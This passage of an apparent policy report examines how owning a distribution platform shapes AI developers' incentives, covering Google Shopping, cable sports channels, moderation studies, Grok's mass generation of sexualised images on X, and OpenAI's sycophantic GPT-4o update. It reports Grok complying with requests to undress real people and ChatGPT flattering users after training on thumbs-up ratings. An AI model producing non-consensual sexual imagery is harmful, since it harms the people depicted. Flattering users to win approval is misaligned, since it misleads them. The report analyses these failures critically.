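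The European Commission found that competitors appeared on average on page four of Google's search results, according to Tom's Hardware's *European Commission Fines Google 2.42 Billion Euro For Promoting Google Shopping*. The first page got about 95% of clicks, and the top result on the second page got only about 1%. *Not the result Google was searching for following expensive EC shopping spree*, a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reports that traffic to Google's service in the UK rose 45-fold while traffic to certain competitors fell by 85%. These figures compare traffic before and after the change, so they also reflect anything else that happened in the meantime, including improvements to Google's service. But few people look at page four, so placement probably explains much of the difference.

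Google appealed twice. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled one of the Commission's findings, because it saw no proof that the practice had even potentially harmed competition among general search engines. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's second appeal in September 2024. It said that a dominant company does not necessarily break competition law by favoring its own products over competitors'. The court found that Google had broken the law because of the characteristics of this market and its conduct in this case.

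The dispute over Google's rankings has continued under a newer EU law, the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search still gave better rankings to Google's own shopping, flight, train and accommodation services.

### Sports channels and rival distributors

American cable television provides evidence on both the benefits and the harms of integration. In the 2000s, a typical household could buy television service from a local cable company or from one of two satellite companies. Some cable companies also owned regional sports networks, the channels that showed local teams' games.

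Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, studied this industry with data from 2000 to 2010. They estimated what households watched and bought, and how distributors set prices and bargained with channels over fees. They used the estimates to simulate what would happen if sports channels and distributors merged or separated.

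The benefit comes from removing the second mark-up, which here is most of the monthly per-subscriber fee that a distributor pays a separately owned channel. That fee was $2.85 for Comcast's sports channel in Philadelphia, according to University of Minnesota lecture notes on the study. A cable company that owns the channel also has more reason to include it in its packages.

But the owner can also refuse to sell the channel to satellite companies, or charge them more for it, so that sports fans switch to cable. Comcast kept its Philadelphia channel off satellite television for years. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had rules requiring cable companies to share the channels they owned. At first the rules covered only channels delivered by satellite, and Comcast sent this one over land.

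Crawford and colleagues found that, on average, integration benefited both consumers and society as a whole when regulators enforced the access rules. The rules prevented the owner from withholding its channel but still let it pass on the savings from integration. The result relies on a model of how companies would bargain and set prices under different owners, so it is less direct evidence than an experiment would provide.

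### What a platform gives up by moderating

A social network has to decide whether to remove posts that many of its users dislike but still read. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hiding such posts. They recruited 742 American users, mostly through ads on Twitter, and had them install a browser extension. After two weeks of only recording activity, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen half of the participants. It hid anything that roughly 30% or more of human raters would be expected to call toxic.

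The hiding lasted six weeks and had these effects:

| Platform | Share of content hidden | Change in daily time | Change in daily ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 4.9% | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | −2.3 (−27%) |
| Twitter | 7.2% | No clear change | −0.5 (−6%) |
| YouTube | 6.3% | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) | Not measured |

The ad figures include the few ads that the extension hid, so the drop came from people using the sites less.

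Advertisers paid Facebook about $6.72 per thousand ad views in 2022, so 2.3 fewer views a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents per user each day, or about $5.60 a year if the effect lasted all year. Twitter lost fewer views and charged only $1.74 per thousand, so it would lose about 32 cents per user a year. These amounts cover only use on computers. To recover the lost revenue, Facebook would have to charge about 37% more for each remaining ad, and Twitter about 6% more.

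Advertisers might pay extra to appear on a more pleasant site, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect the effect is small. They point out that many advertisers complained about the content near their ads after Musk bought Twitter. The average price per thousand views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

Some of the lost time went to competitors. People who had toxic posts hidden from them spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social networks such as Reddit. A platform would presumably lose less time if its competitors moderated just as strictly. The participants' own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. That benefits the people who read those posts, but the platform may earn nothing from it.

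A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain why toxic posts hold attention. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though swearing made no clear difference to the amount. People can therefore engage more with posts they would rather avoid.

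The field experiment may overstate how much moderation hurts a platform in the long run. In Liu and colleagues' theory, moderation pays because it attracts people who would otherwise stay away, but everyone in the experiment was already on social media. The extension also changed only what participants saw, not the rest of the network. If a platform hid toxic posts for everyone, it might gain new users, and its existing users might change what they post.

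Platforms also influence what people see by ranking posts, even when they remove nothing. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

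The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection only slightly better overall, by 0.06, and liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

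Milli and colleagues did not measure revenue, but their results suggest that some of the time Twitter gained came from political tweets that people didn't particularly want. Losing that time might do users little harm, but it would still reduce an advertising platform's revenue.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility. The drop in hostility, however, came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. The study's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

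A platform can profit from anger without owning an AI model. Musk owned Twitter at the time of the study but had not yet founded xAI.

### When the owner makes the content

Good placement is probably as valuable for an AI product as it was for a shopping service. An AI answer at the top of a search page gets the position that Google gave its shopping boxes, and people who don't scroll down to a competing price comparison site are unlikely to look for a competing assistant. But as with Amazon's brands, some people may prefer the owner's product regardless of placement.

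Farronato and colleagues estimate that the products in their shopping experiment cost about $15 each to supply, and in an earlier study they found Amazon brands in only a fifth of searches. An AI model can answer almost any search for a tiny fraction of that cost. The platform's owner can therefore fill much more of it with its own material and keep revenue it might otherwise have to share with the people who make the content.

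An AI developer can also change the content itself in response to what users do, whereas Twitter's algorithm could only choose from tweets people had already written. Milli and colleagues note that rewarding angry tweets may encourage people to write more of them, but this happens gradually, as many separate users adapt. A developer can train its model directly on clicks, ratings and replies. If people click on things that upset them, the model could learn to produce more of those things, even if nobody at the company wants that.

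Being able to retrain the model can also make moderation cheaper. But if the model's abusive posts were keeping people on the site, the developer would still lose advertising revenue by removing them.

The cable evidence is harder to apply to AI. No other channel could replace the one showing the home team's games, but Korinek and Vipra judged the leading AI models to be close substitutes in 2024. A developer that keeps its model off other platforms may therefore do them little harm. A platform with billions of users is much harder to replace than a model, so an AI version of the cable rules would probably need to give competing assistants access to the platform.

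None of these studies examined safety testing before release. Evidence on whether owning a platform makes a developer test more or less has to come from the AI companies.

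## Grok on X

In less than two weeks around the start of 2026, Grok's account on X posted millions of sexualised images. Many were altered photographs of real women, and some appeared to show children. Journalists, researchers and regulators have since examined how X and xAI built the image feature, what they knew about its risks and how they responded.

Musk already controlled both companies when xAI took over X on 28 March 2025. X had offered Grok in various forms since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a legal news summary. Because the merger didn't change who was in charge, we would learn little about the effect of owned distribution by comparing Grok before and after it.

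### The push for more use

Musk left his post in the US government in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI's offices. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. Some of the former employees spoke only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Two of the reporters' sources said that Musk then championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok.

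Grok subscriptions have a flat price, so longer conversations do not directly bring in more money. If the two sources are right, Musk was probably pursuing growth and loyalty more than immediate revenue.

The evidence about Grok's companions, which are animated characters with their own personalities, is firmer because it comes from documents. xAI released one called Ani a few weeks after Musk's return. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained the companions' standing instructions. The model was to play Ani as jealous and possessive, and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion was to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

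The app gave people more reasons to come back. *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes push notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. Users could raise their "relationship level" by spending time with a companion and unlock clothing for it by keeping up a streak. xAI was therefore using both the model and the app to increase engagement. It didn't need X to do this, since any developer with its own chat app could do the same.

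xAI also changed what it taught the model. Three people told the Post that the company had originally advised staff to skip sexual material when they labelled Grok's outputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. Two said that this had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator recalled frequent requests to "undress" someone from that spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one person's recollection, but the problem was also public by then. In June, a post on X about Grok altering photos of women got more than 27 million views.

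### Image editing arrives on X

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. A user who saw a stranger's photograph could tag Grok in a reply and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Other tools could already make such pictures, but X removed the steps of finding a tool and finding somewhere to post the result.

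*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis of data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X.

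That is a fourteenfold increase, but Musk's posts may not explain all of it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, says the editing feature launched on 29 December. If so, people could use it on only two of the nine earlier days, and the comparison captures the effect of the new feature as well as Musk's publicity.

### How many images were sexualised

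The Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, all from the first week of January. One model identified images that contained women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or about 1.8 million images over the nine days, contained sexualised imagery of women.

The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and it classed an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or 65%, met the definition. Applying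 that rate to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images.

The broader definition, which would include Musk's picture of himself, for instance, probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Neither method could establish whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, so neither figure is a count of non-consensual images.

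The CCDH's best-known figure, 23,338 sexualised images that appeared to show children, is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample, each representing about 231 images on X. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could change the estimate by as much. If 20 of the 101 images showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600.

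A separate sample suggests a lower number. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images that the nonprofit had collected by 5 January. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or younger. Researchers reviewed those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *Flash Report*. The same share of all 4.6 million images would be about 7,000. The two groups used different definitions and covered different dates, so this estimate doesn't correct the CCDH's figure of 23,000, but it suggests that the true number is less certain than that figure implies.

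Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" made by Grok. This does not contradict either estimate, because both include children in bikinis or similar clothing. Images of clothed children could still be sexualised, and some could be illegal.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Many of Grok's pictures were milder than those videos, but Grok produced far more pictures in days than the forum had accumulated videos in years.

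### The restrictions and how well they worked

X first limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The Times dates this to 8 January, and other outlets to the 9th. The restriction sharply reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still undress people in images, and Grok's website still made sexual images for free, according to Futurism. Critics accused X of charging for abuse instead of stopping it. The paywall also gave people who wanted these images a reason to subscribe.

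On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*). X also promised to block such images where they were illegal, and xAI said it would do the same in the Grok app.

Early tests of the limits gave mixed results. Common Sense Media's testers found on 15 January that a free account could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily. A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Post found that American users could still make revealing pictures of real people in the app. The limits therefore seem to have worked best on requests for bikinis, the most notorious kind, when users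 made them publicly on X.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. Five months after the restrictions, the company had still not found and removed these images. Their presence does not prove that Grok was still making them, because some could have dated from before the restrictions.

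### What the surge did for use and revenue

Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images. Major news events also bring people to X, so some of the surge may have had nothing to do with Grok. Grok was posting about half a million images a day on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, so people making pictures could account for only a small part of the activity. Many more people may have come to look at the pictures or to condemn them, which also counts as engagement.

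The Grok app gained users too. Average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures the Post obtained from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Grok rose into the top ten free apps on Apple's App Store, after ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT. Musk was promoting a new model at the time, which may explain some of the increase. Some people may also have moved to the app after X limited image editing on its site.

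Growth continued after the restrictions. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose 31%, from 89 million in December 2025 to 117 million in March 2026. The combined audience of X and Grok grew by only 6%. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many people first came because of the scandal and how many would have come anyway.

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, close to its 2025 quarterly average of about $800 million. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) calculates that this was about a third less than Twitter alone had taken in during an earlier quarter. Subscription revenue rose from a year earlier, but SpaceX does not say how many people subscribed to use the image tools.

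The surge therefore seems to have brought attention and users, but there is little sign that it brought much money. Attention can still help a company attract investors. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley academic who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies are trying to show their user bases are growing.

Owning a platform did not make this outcome inevitable. Google and Meta own much larger platforms, and the biggest AI companies have typically put strict limits on editing pictures of real people. Grok's weak position may have mattered as much as who owned X, because a developer far behind its competitors has more to gain from attention and fewer customers to lose. Musk's taste for provocation probably mattered too.

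Separate ownership was not much of a check either. Apple and Google distribute Grok through their app stores but don't own it. The Jerusalem Post reported that American lawmakers asked both companies to remove Grok and X from their stores. At the start of February, Grok was still among the top free apps in Apple's store.

### Moderation by two teams in one company

A company that owns both the model and the platform should be able to spot a problem in one and fix it in the other. Accounts from inside X and xAI suggest the companies did not do this.

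Platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by comparing each image with a database of known illegal images. This works well when people keep sharing the same files, but an image that Grok has just made is not in the database, so the filter cannot match it. One of the Post's sources said this left X's filters poorly equipped for the new images. The obvious place to stop them was at the model, before Grok's account posted them.

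X's safety staff needed help from xAI for that. Two people told the Post that the staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. This counts against the idea that common ownership makes coordination easy. Separate companies would have needed a contract, and such contracts often specify who must handle problems.

But poor communication cannot be the whole explanation. Two people also said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. If so, people with the power to act had been told of the risk and released the feature anyway. Former employees may have reasons to blame their managers, and neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. But the public complaints from June 2025 also make it hard to believe that the risk surprised the company.

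X removed many of the images, but 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January. Some removals were incomplete, because an image could remain available at its own web address after the post was gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The companies gave several explanations. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot runs that account, so the post may not have been a considered company statement. TechSpot reported that an X spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking"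 of prompts gets around this, the company fixes the bug immediately.

In its reply, X treats Grok as a tool and the user as the author. The user does bear responsibility, but xAI trained the model to comply, and X published the result under Grok's name. Suspending a user also doesn't stop the next person from making the same request.

Most of the harm fell on people who had not asked for the pictures. A woman whose photograph Grok altered might have left X or never had an account. In theoretical work on shared safety investment, a single owner invests more in safety than two separate firms because it collects the full reward from customers who value safety. But the people asking Grok for these pictures wanted less safety, and their targets had little influence over X's revenue.

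### Who tested the feature

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources. OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of people on similar teams. OpenAI also owns the app through which most people use its models, so the difference in team size is weak evidence about whether owning distribution reduces testing.

The figure also leaves out some of the people responsible for safety. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons, while a small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour. X also had its own safety staff. Three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, shortly before the editing tools spread across X. xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

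Even a small team could have discovered that Grok undressed people on request, since users had been showing this publicly for months. A larger team might have been harder to overrule, but management already knew most of what more testing would have shown.

Testing might have mattered more for other features. Common Sense Media used accounts set up for teenagers aged 13 to 17 to hold long conversations with Good Rudi, the only companion available to them. Good Rudi eventually began replying in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit sexual content. A short test before release could easily miss this. Grok's account on X, the version with the largest potential audience, also had weaker safeguards than the Grok app. The testers found that it followed looser rules and was more permissive of abuse and conspiracy theories.

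### The European Commission's case

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess systemic risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical or mental health. They must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

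These duties apply to the platform's design as well as to individual posts. A platform that removes every reported illegal image could still break the law if it launched an image tool without properly considering how people would misuse it.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. It mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether X sent the Commission a specific risk assessment before deploying Grok's features, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended an older case about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, to cover X's switch to one based on Grok (PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). If xAI's model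 both writes posts and helps rank them, a flaw in it could affect much more of what people see.

X did not mention Grok or assess it as a potential risk in any of the three annual risk reports it has produced, according to a forthcoming study described in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" on the grounds that its controls were managing it.

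Vergnolle examined how Grok and X are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases. X might argue that Grok is a separate service and so falls outside its reports. But SpaceX's prospectus supports Vergnolle's view, since it promotes Grok's "deep integration with X" as a competitive advantage, and a connection that close seems relevant to a risk assessment as well as to investors.

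X may have written its annual reports too early to cover the editing tools that arrived in December 2025. That would not explain why the reports left out Grok altogether, since it had been on X since 2024. The lack of an assessment before launch also matters more if the reports were too early, because an annual report can come too late for a feature that becomes popular in two days.

The case was still open in early December 2026. Opening it did not imply that X had broken the law, and the Commission can still order interim measures, accept commitments from X or find a breach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. Such cases are slow; the Commission opened one against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily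 finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, 6% would be about $190 million for X and xAI alone and about $1.1 billion for all of SpaceX, so the possible fine depends partly on which company the Commission treats as the provider.

X is fighting an earlier DSA fine of €120 million, which the Commission imposed in late 2025 over X's blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to these images. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge in the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it would defend its decision. Any fine over Grok would probably meet similar resistance.

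### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not xAI

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from UK users, whether it had removed them quickly, and whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The EU has a similar requirement for risk assessments.

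Ofcom could not investigate xAI's standalone Grok service for creating the same kinds of images. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that Grok posts on X is in scope because other users can see it. An identical image that the Grok app makes in a private conversation, without searching the internet, is generally out of scope unless it is pornographic. Even then, the service's duty is to check users' ages, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February.

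Although X and xAI belonged to one company and used the same model, British law allowed Ofcom to examine what appeared on the social network but not how the standalone Grok service made images. Data protection law and criminal law partly filled this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an inquiry into X and xAI that covers how they developed and deployed Grok. On 6 February, it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

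Ofcom also announced it would test X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Its October update does not say whether those accounts could still get Grok to make intimate images.

On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the duties to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the reasons. Its investigators had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X that should have been restricted. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom also said that narrowing the case would let it finish the rest sooner.

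Ofcom made no findings on the duties it set aside and may return to them. Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material are illegal content, so the main questions about Grok remain in the case. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

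### The French inquiry and the American lawsuits

French prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case over allegations that include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, manipulation of X's algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data. Musk ignored a summons to answer questions in April 2026, when the inquiry was still under way.

Vergnolle cites a March 2026 report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. SpaceX bought xAI, including X, on 2 February, less than a month after the surge, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A higher valuation could have been worth far more to Musk than a few weeks of extra advertising revenue. But the timing alone doesn't show intent, and Musk may have promoted the bikini pictures simply because he found them funny.

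In the US, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Private plaintiffs have accused xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails". Vergnolle still described these as accusations and claims in December 2026. SpaceX acknowledged in its filings that it faced investigations and lawsuits over sexualised images. It warned investors that such inquiries could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)).

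SpaceX has also begun to account for Grok's legal costs. Its prospectus put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, as Clubic reported in June. By August it had set aside $354 million for lawsuits that it expected to lose or settle (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). Grok's share could be much smaller, because SpaceX's legal disputes at the time included privacy and patent cases as well as Grok's deepfakes (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). The full amount equals more than 40% of what X and Grok earned in the first quarter. Costs of that size could change an owner's decision about a feature, but SpaceX published these figures months after the surge, when the new users had already arrived.

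## ChatGPT: user feedback in training, usage targets and advertising

Grok's pictures did harm partly because anyone on X could see them. A ChatGPT answer normally reaches one person, but owning the app lets OpenAI observe which answers people like and whether they come back, and train the next version of the model on what it learns. In April 2025, this kind of training helped produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also sold advertising in the app, which gives it another reason to care how much people use ChatGPT.

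### How users' ratings entered training

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Because OpenAI runs the app, it receives these ratings directly, along with the rated conversations. A developer whose model is used in another company's app would have to get such data from that company.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the ratings contributed to the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had already released several major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, the company took a model that had learned from a large body of text, trained it on examples of good answers, and then used reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct,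 helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for the model, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

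A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and training compares two replies. A frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Nobody has to decide that the model should flatter people. (The scores are only illustrative, as OpenAI did not give the real ones.)

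### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI put new versions through several checks. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could cause and bad answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide. Staff who specialised in the model's behaviour also talked to each new version at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions and usage with those of other users.

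For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update and tested a handful on users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

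The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH update was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's internal messaging system to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says some testers felt the model was "slightly" off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, managers knew of the testers' doubts and released the update because its metrics were good.

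Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that users liked, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked its answers. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good for people. The staff testers applied a different standard and noticed the problem.

OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The app kept giving OpenAI's managers encouraging figures to rely on instead, although owning it did not prevent the company from building a test.

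### The rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Some users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

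Owning the app helped OpenAI here because it could change both the instructions and the model for everyone who used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put that at 500 million people each week. A developer that only sold access to its model could have restored the old one, but would have had to rely on its customers to change their own instructions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, which staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Keeping GG therefore meant accepting some sycophancy to preserve those improvements, and was not simply a choice of engagement over safety.

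OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would give staff testers' impressions more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions in training.

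These rules address the specific mistake well. But OpenAI's managers still decide whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to stop a release, and no outside customer has to approve the update before it reaches the public.

### Daily use as a target

ChatGPT began in 2022 as a demonstration, and some OpenAI staff at first saw little point in measuring its use. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that it was controversial in early 2023 when the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

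In October 2025 Turley sent all employees an announcement labelled "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the message, he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and complained that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

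OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), posted two months before the memo, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But in the same post, OpenAI said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly and monthly.

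OpenAI can therefore pursue more daily users without breaking its promise about time spent. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning and someone who talks to it for six hours a day each count as one daily user, so a target for daily users gives OpenAI no direct reward for increasing the time people spend. But return rates can also mislead, because people were more likely to come back daily to HH, the version that flattered them most.

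OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more. Even so, a company trying to increase time spent would be encouraging the kind of use associated with the worst outcomes.

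OpenAI had faced a similar question as a supplier. In 2020 Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends, was using OpenAI's model through the API. Some OpenAI employees worried about emotionally dependent users and sexual conversations, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

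In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would again be able to act like a friend, and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

OpenAI's handling of a customer's app and of its own came four years apart, and by the later case it had new safeguards and much stronger competitors. These differences make it hard to conclude that OpenAI was stricter with the customer's app. In both periods its employees could see the risk. By 2025 the company also had a large consumer business that would benefit directly if people felt attached to the product.

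### What OpenAI changed and measured

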